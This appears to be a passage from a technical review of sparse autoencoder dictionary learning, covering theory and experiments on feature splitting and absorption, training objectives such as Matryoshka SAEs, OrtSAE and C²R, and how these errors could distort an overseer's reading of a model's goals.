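Peng and colleagues assume that the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true, so that every text's representation is a weighted sum of M atomic directions, a_1 to a_M, with weights z_1 to z_M. At most K of the weights are above zero for any one text. The directions have length 1 and must differ enough that two different sets of weights, each with at most K above zero, never give the same vector. Formally, if A is the matrix whose columns are the directions, there is a fixed γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries.

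By the uniqueness theorem, no other dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer than K active latents per text. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M latents in total must use at least 2K active latents for some texts. For example, if a model had a million atoms and never used more than 100 at once, a dictionary with one latent fewer would need at least 200 active latents for some texts.

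The theorem also requires varied data, so the nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes doesn't contradict it, even though that dictionary uses one active latent where separate colours and shapes need two. Every set of K atoms must occur together in many different proportions, and a "blue square" latent can't reproduce a strong "blue" with a weak "square". Peng and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist, and note that such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against the hypothesis it starts from.

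### The recovery principle

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than M and only approximate the activations. Peng and colleagues use an example to explain why such dictionaries might still find atoms. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk from the window every day could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would then need a word like "nosidewalk", and "nosidewalk sidewalktree" uses as many words as "tree" and "sidewalk" together. The invented word helps less as the situations become more varied.

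The recovery principle makes this precise. Let p_i be the share of texts in which atom i is present, and number the atoms from most to least common. The tail mass of a dictionary with m latents is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit:

T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M

The dictionary recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

for a constant C that doesn't depend on m or M. Recovery means that one latent has nearly the atom's direction and, above some threshold, fires on nearly the same texts. The tail shrinks as the dictionary grows, so rarer and rarer atoms meet the condition.

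The proof starts from a dictionary that keeps the m most common atoms. This dictionary's error is at most proportional to the tail mass. The theorem assumes that training comes within a constant factor of the best possible error, so the trained dictionary's error is also at most proportional to the tail mass. Misrepresenting an atom that is common compared with the tail would push the error above that bound. The trained dictionary must therefore accurately represent most combinations that contain the atom, and those combinations share only that atom.

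The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th atom falls as 1/i², the guaranteed number of atoms grows only as the square root of m, so going from 512 to 131,072 latents, a factor of 256, would guarantee just 16 times as many atoms. But SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on simulated data recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

The theorem also excludes some kinds of splitting by assumption. Its condition on γ applies to the learned dictionary too, and implies that no two latents have a cosine similarity above 1 − γ². Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce this limit, so the theorem can't show that training avoids spreading one direction over several nearly identical latents.

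### Parents, children and a false exclusion

The basic recovery principle requires each atom to occur sometimes without each of the others, but a child never occurs without its parent. A second version therefore covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. Each family needs three latents, so the condition becomes p_i ≥ C · T(m/3), with m/3 rounded down, where p_i is the parent's frequency and the tail mass T counts families.

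This version guarantees that latents fire at the right times, but it doesn't guarantee the child's direction. If z_j is above zero only when z_i is, then for any λ ≥ 0

z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + λz_j) a_i + z_j (a_j − λa_i)

The right-hand side describes a dictionary whose parent latent fires too strongly and whose child latent subtracts the excess. Both latents fire on the same texts as before, and the reconstruction doesn't change.

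A negative λ gives the absorbing solutions that Chanin and colleagues described in "A is for Absorption". Peng and colleagues rule these out by assuming that a child can be much stronger than its parent. If "dog" has strength 1 and "animal" has strength 0.1, subtracting more than a tenth of "dog" from "animal" would give a negative strength, which an SAE can't produce. In the basic toy model of absorption, both concepts always had strength 1, so absorption reconstructed everything perfectly. The two theories therefore disagree partly because they assume different strengths. A text that is strongly about dogs is unlikely to be only faintly about animals, which favours Chanin and colleagues' assumption. However, a model's internal strengths need not match the meaning of the text that closely.

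The freedom in λ has a consequence for reading goals, though this is an inference that nobody has tested. Suppose a model values all animals alike, so that w = a_i, and the atoms are orthogonal. The true readout weight of "dog" is w·a_j = 0. In the altered dictionary it is

w·(a_j − λa_i) = −λ

With λ = 1, the weights of "animal" and "dog" are 1 and −1. In a dictionary with exact directions, these weights would mean that the model protects every animal except dogs. The total for a dog is still right, because the "animal" latent fires at 2 and contributes 2, while the "dog" latent contributes −1. If training forces decoder directions to have length 1, the false weight is −0.71. The dictionary produces a false exclusion even though its latents fire at exactly the right times, whereas absorption can hide a real one. An L1 penalty would discourage this error because the firing strengths increase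 with λ, but a top-k loss would not, because it is the same for every λ.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained top-k SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million embeddings from each model.

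The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues matched latents one to one across dictionaries, counting a pair only if its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionary with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of latents for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. At 32,768 latents, the shares were 48.5 and 38.9 per cent. The theory also predicts that latents that fire often are more likely to persist, and they were, especially in the larger dictionaries.

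A second prediction is that two dictionaries trained on different datasets will share the atoms that are common in both datasets. Between 26 and 59 per cent of dictionary directions matched across five mixtures of training data, two of which separated datasets that use Wikipedia from those that don't. For comparison, principal component analysis finds the directions along which the data vary most. At most 15 per cent of those directions matched, with a median of 1 per cent, so similarity between the datasets alone doesn't explain the overlap.

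Neither result rules out absorption, since an absorbed parent latent keeps its direction and only stops firing on the child. Peng and colleagues also matched latents by how their activation strengths vary across texts, and about 60 to 66 per cent of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries persisted by that measure. But this measure isn't sensitive enough to rule out absorption either. In the absorption example, where the parent occurs in 25 per cent of cases and the child in 5 per cent, a fully absorbed parent latent would have a correlation of 0.87 with an intact one, well above the threshold of 0.7.

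The third prediction, that large dictionaries recover both parents and children, bears directly on absorption. The researchers tested it on three hierarchies with known answers: the first letter and first two letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent and firing threshold with the highest F1 on half the data and measured F1 on the other half. Average recovery at every level of each hierarchy was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

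The chosen threshold probably helps, because it discards weak firings that would be included when counting all active latents. The letter latents that Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured in Gemma-2-2B became much less precise as L0 rose. The two results also come from different kinds of model, so they don't directly contradict each other. Peng and colleagues leave tests on the internal activations of ordinary language models to later work.

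### A parent that disappears and comes back

If small dictionaries have a general latent and large ones recover all the atoms, a parent lost to splitting should return as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale feature splitting. They found it for several first letters in the Gemini dictionaries, including "a". The table gives the share of words on which the best latent for "a" fires, by the first two letters of the word:

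| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The middle dictionary has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each one's direction includes some of the "a" direction. The largest dictionary has latents for these prefixes too, along with one that fires on nearly all words beginning with "a".

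Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a "pet" atom that occurs with either "cat" or "dog". If the dictionary has room for only one latent, the best choice is a blend that fires on both animals. With two, the best choices are the parent-and-child pairs described earlier, "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", neither of which fires on all pets. With three, the dictionary can have separate latents for "pet", "cat" and "dog". The pairs and the separate latents both reconstruct the text perfectly, but the separate latents require two active latents per text, while the pairs require only one. A larger dictionary therefore recovers "pet" only if the limit on active latents is loose enough.

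In the experiment, that limit changed along with the size, from k = 32 in dictionaries with up to 4,096 latents to k = 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues gave smaller dictionaries k = 128 as well, the parent was no longer lost. They suggest that too tight a limit may be the main cause of splitting. If so, "a" may have returned more because of the extra active latents than because of the extra width, and the table is weak evidence that width alone restores parents.

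A higher k also had the drawback of reducing the share of latents that persist in all larger dictionaries. The share fell from 72.6 to 58.7 per cent in the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents, and from 69.4 to 63.6 per cent for Nemotron.

The prefix latents also allow a rough estimate of how far the children's directions could mislead a reader. The median cosine similarity between latents for prefixes beginning with "a" was 0.144 in the dictionary with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. If the atoms are orthogonal and every child's direction contains the same amount λ of the parent, positive or negative, two children have a cosine similarity of λ²/(1 + λ²). The medians correspond to a λ of about 0.41 and 0.09. By this estimate, the false readout weights would be small for these prefixes in the largest dictionary, but the estimate doesn't cover concepts such as "profit".

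### Why an L1 penalty keeps splitting hierarchies

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that dictionary learning can't avoid splitting hierarchies. The argument applies to the dictionary that minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty when the latents' strengths are also chosen freely to minimise that loss. This is an idealisation, because real SAEs have to compute the strengths with an encoder.

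Dorrell derives a condition that any two latents must meet in an optimal dictionary. The condition uses one latent's strengths, minus their average and then divided by that average, so that the value is −1 whenever the latent is off. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions must lie in the range these values take on inputs where the other latent is off.

Two independent, rarely firing latents easily meet the condition, because each varies widely while the other is off. But "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so the range contains only −1 and the cosine similarity must be 1, which means the two latents would need identical directions. The earlier calculation of absorption with overlapping directions gives the same result. As the child latent begins to absorb its parent, the penalty initially changes at a rate of c − 1, where c is the overlap, so it falls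 unless c = 1. Splitting and absorption both avoid the problem by producing latents that never fire together.

Dorrell also argues that splitting never stops. As in the "blue square" example, representing an input with one latent that points in its direction has a lower penalty than combining two latents with different directions. With unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary could therefore give every training example its own latent.

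Dorrell tested about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found none that broke the condition on text like the training data. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a latent for words such as "as" and "like" was. These results are consistent with the theory, but the condition is necessary, not sufficient, so a pair that meets it could still be unstable.

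Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in their largest Gemini dictionary, including "Food" with "Potatoes" and "Potatoes" with "Hash browns". They accepted a pair if the parent fired in most of the cases where the child fired, with a lower confidence bound of at least 70 per cent on that share. Their finding is compatible with Dorrell's argument that SAEs lack strict hierarchies, which excludes only pairs in which the child never fires without the parent.

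The unlimited splitting depends on a finite training set. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem assumes that atoms occur in endlessly varied proportions, which no finite list of single-latent descriptions could cover. Their largest dictionary had about one latent for every 700 training embeddings, far fewer than one per example.

The two theories do conflict over how to fix dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. Using fewer than k latents doesn't reduce a top-k SAE's loss, so if k is large enough, training creates no pressure to merge "pet" with "cat". With an L1 penalty, every reduction in the latents' total strength lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues attribute the clusters of similar latents in Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet to a sparsity penalty that was too high, which implies that a lower one would help. But in the simplest model of absorption, any positive penalty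 favours full absorption. Training both kinds of SAE on the same activations, at increasing widths and with a known hierarchy of concepts, would test the two theories against each other.

### Differences between random seeds

If dictionaries recover real atoms, two SAEs trained the same way should largely agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of a single latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison with a more lenient test, matching only decoder directions.

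| Comparison | Model | Latents | Shared between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160m | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge with scale and don't uncover a universal set of features. In the Gemini dictionaries, however, the number of matched latents rose even as their share fell, from 3,564 at a dictionary size of 4,096 to 17,856 at a size of 32,768. The recovery principle predicts this pattern if SAEs reliably find the common atoms and chance determines which of the rare ones they find.

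Other results fit the recovery principle less well. The latents that fired most often in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs appeared in every seed, and the rarest in only one, but a significant number of unshared latents fired more often than the typical shared one. Some unshared latents had clear meanings. A latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had an interpretability score of 0.87, but its counterpart in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Even with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a Pythia dictionary appeared in no other.

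SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than top-k SAEs did. But if, as Dorrell argues, an L1 penalty always favours absorption, two such dictionaries could agree because they share the same error. Agreement between top-k SAEs fell as k rose, even though absorption usually becomes rarer at higher k. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that absorption isn't the main cause of the differences between seeds.

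Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, though, they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that are the same in every run, but each SAE divides these subspaces up differently. Such a subspace may have no correct individual latents to find. An overseer could still add up the contributions of all the latents in it, and that total should vary less between seeds than any single readout weight. Ignoring unstable latents would be risky, because a goal the model seldom acts on might depend on rarely active latents.

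### What a wrong L0 does

The recovery principle assumes that an SAE's sparsity limit equals K, but nobody knows K for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied the effect of setting L0 wrong. One toy model had five concepts with orthogonal directions, each present 40 per cent of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first concept was correlated with each of the other four. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four concepts each took on some of the first concept's direction, with the same sign as the correlation between the two concepts.

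In their example of the negative case, a "French poetry" latent contains a little negative "Harry Potter" because the two seldom occur together. Similarly, if "charity" and "profit" rarely appear in the same text, a "charity" latent might contain some negative "profit". A model that values profit and is indifferent to charity would then have a negative readout weight on "charity" and appear to oppose it.

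In a larger toy model with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had no correct latents, while one with an L0 of 18 still had many correct ones. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 during training found the right concepts, but those that started at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

Researchers commonly compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but here that would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true concepts.

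Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 at which decoder directions are, on average, closest to orthogonal. This method gave the true L0 in the toy model. In Gemma-2-2B, its result agreed with the L0 at which small sets of latents best predicted known labels. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0, which supports Peng and colleagues' diagnosis.

Particular families of concepts may contain errors even when the average is good. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has more than two billion pairs of directions, so a few thousand child latents that had absorbed their parents would hardly change the average.

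## The view that a different training objective can remove the errors

Widening the dictionary or choosing a better L0 does not change the loss, which rewards only accurate reconstruction from few active latents. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) attribute splitting, absorption and composition to this short-sighted objective, and they think simple changes to training can overcome them. Several research groups have proposed such changes, each of which penalizes a different symptom of the errors.

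### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. It puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once, each of which contains all the smaller ones. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used five, made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. If ĥ_j is the reconstruction from dictionary j alone, the loss is

loss = ‖h − ĥ_1‖² + ‖h − ĥ_2‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ_5‖²

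A batch top-k rule limits the number of active latents, as in an ordinary SAE.

Suppose the "animal" latent belongs to a small dictionary and the "dog" latent only to a larger one. In an ordinary SAE, the "dog" latent can take over the "animal" direction without any loss of accuracy, but here the small dictionary has no "dog" latent to make up the difference. If the "animal" latent fires at 1 − δ instead of 1 on a text about a dog, the small dictionary's squared error rises from 1 to 1 + δ². An L1 penalty of weight λ would still fall by λδ, so within the family of SAEs from the absorption proof, the loss is lowest at δ = λ/2, compared with δ = 1 for an ordinary SAE. Under a top-k rule, partial absorption has no benefit. Full absorption frees one place among the active latents but doubles the small dictionary's error on dogs.

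The same pressure works against splitting and composition. A small dictionary has too few latents to give separate ones to commas, full stops and question marks, or to every combination of colour and shape, so it does better with latents for "punctuation", "blue" and "square".

Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE on synthetic data in which concepts form a tree. Its parent latents kept firing when a child concept was present, while an ordinary SAE's did not. They then studied a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on words for girls and women, including names. In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its latent for female names still fired on "Lily". On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the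 Matryoshka SAE's absorption score for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary batch top-k SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, and the ordinary one needed three.

How much protection a concept gets should depend on its place in the order. If a parent and its child both come after latent 30,720, no smaller dictionary contains either, and the loss for that pair is the same as in an ordinary SAE. More than half of the 65,536 latents come after that point. First letters are very common, so their latents probably come early, where the protection is strongest, but the latents for "the client's profit" and its children might not. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the dictionary sizes at random during training, which would separate every pair some of the time, but fixed sizes gave slightly better results on Gemma-2-2B.

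### Feature hedging

A Matryoshka SAE trains its narrow inner dictionaries to reconstruct the input on their own, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) object in *OrtSAE* that these dictionaries merge correlated concepts, a problem known as feature hedging.

A calculation with one latent and two concepts shows why this happens. As in the earlier example, the "animal" direction f1 occurs alone in 20 per cent of inputs and together with the "dog" direction f2 in 5 per cent. Let the single latent have the direction f1 + t·f2, and let it fire at whatever strength fits each input best. Leaving out the bias and any sparsity penalty, the average squared error is

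(0.20 t² + 0.05 (1 − t)²) / (1 + t²)

The error is 0.050 at t = 0, where the latent represents "animal" exactly, and falls to a minimum of 0.038 at t = 0.24. When no other latent represents dogs, including some "dog" in the latent's direction lowers the total error, though it adds a small error on every other animal. Hedging therefore results from minimizing squared error with too few latents, whereas absorption results from the reward for sparsity.

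In a Matryoshka SAE, the large dictionary adds a "dog" latent and pulls the "animal" latent back towards the true direction. The sum of the two dictionaries' errors is lowest at t = 0.12, so the larger dictionary halves the hedging without removing it. The "dog" latent then has to correct what the "animal" latent gets wrong, and its direction becomes f2 − 0.12 f1. The following readout weights come from this example, with each direction scaled so that the latent's own concept has a coefficient of 1:

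| Goal | Correct weights of "animal" and "dog" | Full absorption | Matryoshka SAE with hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All animals alike | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and −0.12 |
| All animals except dogs | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 | 0.88 and −1.12 |

Hedging makes a model that protects all animals look slightly biased against dogs, but it leaves a real exclusion clearly visible, while full absorption would hide it. On these numbers, an overseer should prefer hedging to absorption. The distortion was also small in the toy experiment by Bussmann and colleagues, where the Matryoshka SAE's directions matched the true ones except for small components of other concepts. It could be larger for concepts that occur together more often than animals and dogs do in this example.

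Matryoshka SAEs also reconstruct activations slightly less well than ordinary SAEs. At an L0 of 40, they explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for the ordinary SAE. Training with five nested dictionaries also took about 50 per cent longer.

### Penalties on similar directions

Absorption and composition both make some decoder directions more similar. A "dog" latent that has absorbed "animal" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the "animal" latent, and "blue square" has the same similarity to "blue". Korznikov and colleagues therefore penalize similar decoder directions, an idea that Demian Till had raised in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. To train their orthogonal SAE (OrtSAE), they square each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, average these squares, and add the average to the loss with a weight of 0.25.

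Comparing 65,536 latents with one another at every step would be too slow, so OrtSAE shuffles them into eight groups at each step and finds each latent's nearest neighbour only within its group. Any two latents share a group about one step in eight, which is often enough over a long training run. A version that calculates the penalty only at every fifth step takes less compute and gives similar results.

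One OrtSAE example concerns meaning rather than spelling. An ordinary SAE had a latent that fired only on the word "Queen". Its direction was close to a sum of two OrtSAE directions, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty in general. We would expect this if the ordinary latent had absorbed the general concept and OrtSAE had separated the two.

A penalty of this kind applies whether latents overlap because of a learned error or a real resemblance. If a model stores "apple" and "pear" in overlapping directions, OrtSAE pushes their latents apart anyway. The average similarity between nearest neighbours in OrtSAE dictionaries was close to that of random directions, and it seems unlikely that a model's concepts have so little in common. Jin and colleagues warn that strict orthogonality may push rare latents away from valid directions before they have settled. In their comparison, 4.6 per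 cent of OrtSAE's latents never fired, compared with at most 0.1 per cent in ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs.

The penalty also misses errors in which two latents have negative similarity, because it uses only each latent's most similar neighbour. The false exclusion derived from Peng and colleagues' theory is an error of this kind, in which the "dog" direction contains some negative "animal".

### Consistency across inputs

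Jin and colleagues instead attribute the errors to L1 and top-k penalties treating each input separately, which means an SAE can represent "animal" with one latent in texts about dogs and another in texts about horses. Their method, C²R, calculates a penalty over a whole batch of inputs. For each latent, it squares the activation strength on every input in the batch, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum.

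For a parent and a child latent, let A be the sum of the parent's squared strengths on inputs without the child, C the same sum on inputs with the child, and B the sum of the child's squared strengths. If the child latent absorbs a share α of the parent, the two batch totals add up to

S(α) = √(A + (1 − α)² C) + √(B + α² C)

Jin and colleagues show that S rises with α once α exceeds 1/(1 + √(A/B)), so the penalty then discourages further absorption. This held for 88.1 per cent of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary. The exceptions were mostly pairs with little absorption.

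Below that point, however, S falls as α grows. With the frequencies in the animal example, A/B is 4, and S is lowest when a third of the parent has been absorbed. For the median pair in the Gemma-2-2B dictionary, A/B was about 82, so S is lowest when 10 per cent of the parent has been absorbed. The batch penalty on its own would therefore encourage a small amount of absorption.

The complete penalty avoids this because it multiplies S by the squared cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, counting negative similarities as zero. In the animal example, the product is 0 without absorption, 0.07 when the child has absorbed a third of the parent, and 0.38 when it has absorbed all of it. Removing the last of the absorption therefore depends on the similarity factor, so C²R is more like OrtSAE than its derivation suggests. The main difference is that C²R penalizes pairs most when they fire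 often and strongly, and constrains rare latents less. Like OrtSAE, it does not penalize negative components.

The factor also prevents the method from merging unrelated concepts. When Jin and colleagues left it out, reconstruction became much worse, but the automated interpretability score rose to 0.99, the highest in that comparison. That score measures how well descriptions of the latents predict when they fire, so an overseer who used it to choose a dictionary would have chosen the faulty one trained without the factor.

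### Built-in hierarchies and labelled concepts

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives an SAE two levels, with general latents at the top and specific ones below. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss includes the error from reconstructing with the top level alone. A "bi-orthogonality" penalty also pushes the encoder row of one top-level latent to be orthogonal to the decoder direction of another. This is meant to prevent duplicates, such as several latents for "dog", but it wouldn't prevent absorption. In the absorption proof, the parent's encoder row is f1 − δf2 and the child's decoder direction is f2 + δf1. Their dot product is δ − δ = 0 for every δ, so the penalty is zero whether or not the child has absorbed the parent.

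*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the SAE so that it picks active latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution from the activation vector before choosing the next to fit what remains. Directions at different levels of a hierarchy can then be nearly orthogonal while siblings overlap, which suits families such as fruits better than OrtSAE's penalty does. Picking latents in this order doesn't rule out absorption either. When the activation vector is f1 + f2, the procedure picks an absorbing latent, which matches the whole vector, over the "animal" latent, which matches half of it. Subtracting the absorbing latent's contribution then leaves nothing for the "animal" latent to fit.

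*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a method meant to make the improved dictionaries more stable. It points out that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents from one run to the next or at different levels of sparsity. An overseer who found a goal with one Matryoshka SAE might not find it with another.

Supervised dictionaries avoid the problem because researchers choose the concepts instead of discovering them. They label examples of each concept and fit a direction to each label, so the "profit" direction covers the client's profit if the labelled examples do. *SAEBench* notes that this requires knowledge of the particular task and is therefore hard to scale. The method is more useful for checking a suspected goal than for finding one nobody has thought of.

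### How researchers score the improvements

Most of these proposals rely on the absorption test in *SAEBench*, which revises the original first-letter metric. A linear probe supplies the direction p for a letter, and k-sparse probing, which looks for the few latents that best predict the letter, identifies its main latents. For each word, M is the sum of what the main latents contribute along p, and O is the sum of the positive contributions from all other latents. If the probe classifies the word correctly and M is smaller than the activation's own component along p, the word's score is

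O / (O + M)

Otherwise, the word's score is 0. If the main latents contribute 6 and the others 4, the word scores 0.4, so the metric now counts partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. A dictionary's score is the average over all words the probe gets right.

The revised score can count omission as absorption, because the published settings require no minimum contribution from the other latents. Suppose the activation's component along p is 10, the main latents are inactive and all the other latents together contribute 0.1. The word scores 0.1/0.1 = 1, the same as for complete absorption, although 99 per cent of the component is missing from the dictionary's reconstruction and no child latent has taken over representing the letter.

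Bussmann and colleagues and Jin and colleagues measure composition by the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary. "Blue square" and "blue circle" have a similarity of 0.5, while separate latents for colours and shapes have a similarity of 0. But a dictionary with only the composed latents "blue square", "red circle" and "green triangle" would also score a perfect 0, because no two of them share a part. The measure is a particularly poor test of OrtSAE and C²R, since both train on this quantity.

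Korznikov and colleagues, like Leask and colleagues, use a meta-SAE. It has a quarter as many units as the SAE has latents, with four active per direction, and they measure how much of the variance in the latents' directions it explains. The less it explains, the harder the latents are to break down into shared parts. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the explained variance was 0.49 for an ordinary batch top-k SAE, 0.35 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.34 for OrtSAE. Random directions would also be hard to break down, so the lower figures are evidence of less composition only if the latents are still meaningful. The latents' automated interpretability scores, at least, were about the same for all three kinds of SAE.

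### Reported results

All the dictionaries in the following table have 65,536 latents. Lower is better for absorption and nearest-neighbour similarity, and higher is better for reconstruction.

| Source, model and layer | L0 | SAE | Absorption | Nearest-neighbour similarity | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 40 | Batch top-k | 0.49 | – | 72% of variance |
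| | 40 | Matryoshka | 0.05 | – | 70% of variance |
| Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 70 | Batch top-k | 0.220 | 0.354 | 84.3% of variance |
| | 70 | Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.148 | 81.1% of variance |
| | 70 | OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.112 | 83.6% of variance |
| Korznikov and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 70 | Batch top-k | 0.148 | 0.327 | 76.9% of variance |
| | 70 | Matryoshka | 0.022 | 0.149 | 72.2% of variance |
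| | 70 | OrtSAE | 0.070 | 0.107 | 76.2% of variance |
| Jin and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 100 | Batch top-k | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 (KL score) |
| | 100 | Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 (KL score) |
| | 100 | OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 (KL score) |
| | 100 | C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 (KL score) |

Only rows from the same block are comparable, because the blocks differ in L0, which strongly affects absorption, and in layer or model. Bussmann and colleagues also trained on different text from the other two groups. The KL score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when reconstructions replace its activations, where 1 is perfect, so it isn't comparable to a share of variance. Jin and colleagues describe absorption as how often the general latents fail to fire, whereas the formula in *SAEBench* gives an average share.

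In every block, Matryoshka SAEs have the least absorption and the worst reconstruction, while OrtSAE and C²R reconstruct about as well as an ordinary SAE and have much less absorption, though more than a Matryoshka SAE. It is uncertain whether C²R has less absorption than OrtSAE. Jin and colleagues trained each kind of SAE five times, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for absorption overlap (0.047 to 0.084 for C²R and 0.062 to 0.102 for OrtSAE).

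The size of the problem also varies between models. On Qwen3-8B, an ordinary batch top-k SAE scored only 0.007, which C²R lowered to 0.002. All four kinds of SAE needed the same number of latents per letter on that model, so there was very little error for the new objectives to remove.

*SAEBench* compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found that absorption increased with width for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Automated interpretability scores also generally rose with width, so the latents became easier to describe even as more of them had exceptions that the descriptions would miss.

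### Decomposing the computation instead of the activations

On a more radical version of this view, no penalty is enough as long as an SAE learns only from activations, because activations depend on the text as well as the model. If "client" and "profit" often occur together, an SAE may lower its training loss with a latent for the pair, even when every later layer processes the two separately. Retraining the SAE on other text could then change its latents even though the model is the same. On this view, the right units are those the model uses in its computation, and researchers should look for them in how the model uses its activations or in its weights.

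End-to-end dictionaries were an early step in this direction. Their training objective replaces some or all of the reconstruction error with a measure of how much the model's output changes when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. This objective doesn't reward using latents for details that don't affect the output. But it still has to reward sparsity, and the absorption proof applies without modification because a perfect reconstruction also preserves the model's output.

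Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into a sum of simpler components, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. In the animal example, a model that protects all animals alike computes f1·h. Its readout has no part that deals with dogs, so a decomposition of the weights should not add one, however often dogs appear in the text. This would remove the spurious "dog" entry that absorption creates.

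The exclusion of dogs is harder. The readout f1 − f2 can be described as one component, or as two, one for animals and one for dogs. Both components in the second description are active on a text about a dog, so a preference for few active components favours the first description. Its single component is faithful to the computation, but a label based on the texts with the largest readout could still miss the exclusion, as it can with an absorbing latent.

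Defenders of activation-based methods can reply that an overseer wants a goal stated in concepts, and that a model's activations represent what a text is about. The objection and the reply concern different parts of the task, since activations can show when the model recognises the client's profit or other profit, and weights can show whether it treats the two differently.

### From first letters to the concepts in a goal

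A lower absorption score shows that a training method has reduced absorption in a hierarchy where the parent features are very common and the child features mostly represent single words. Tests with other concepts give more mixed results.

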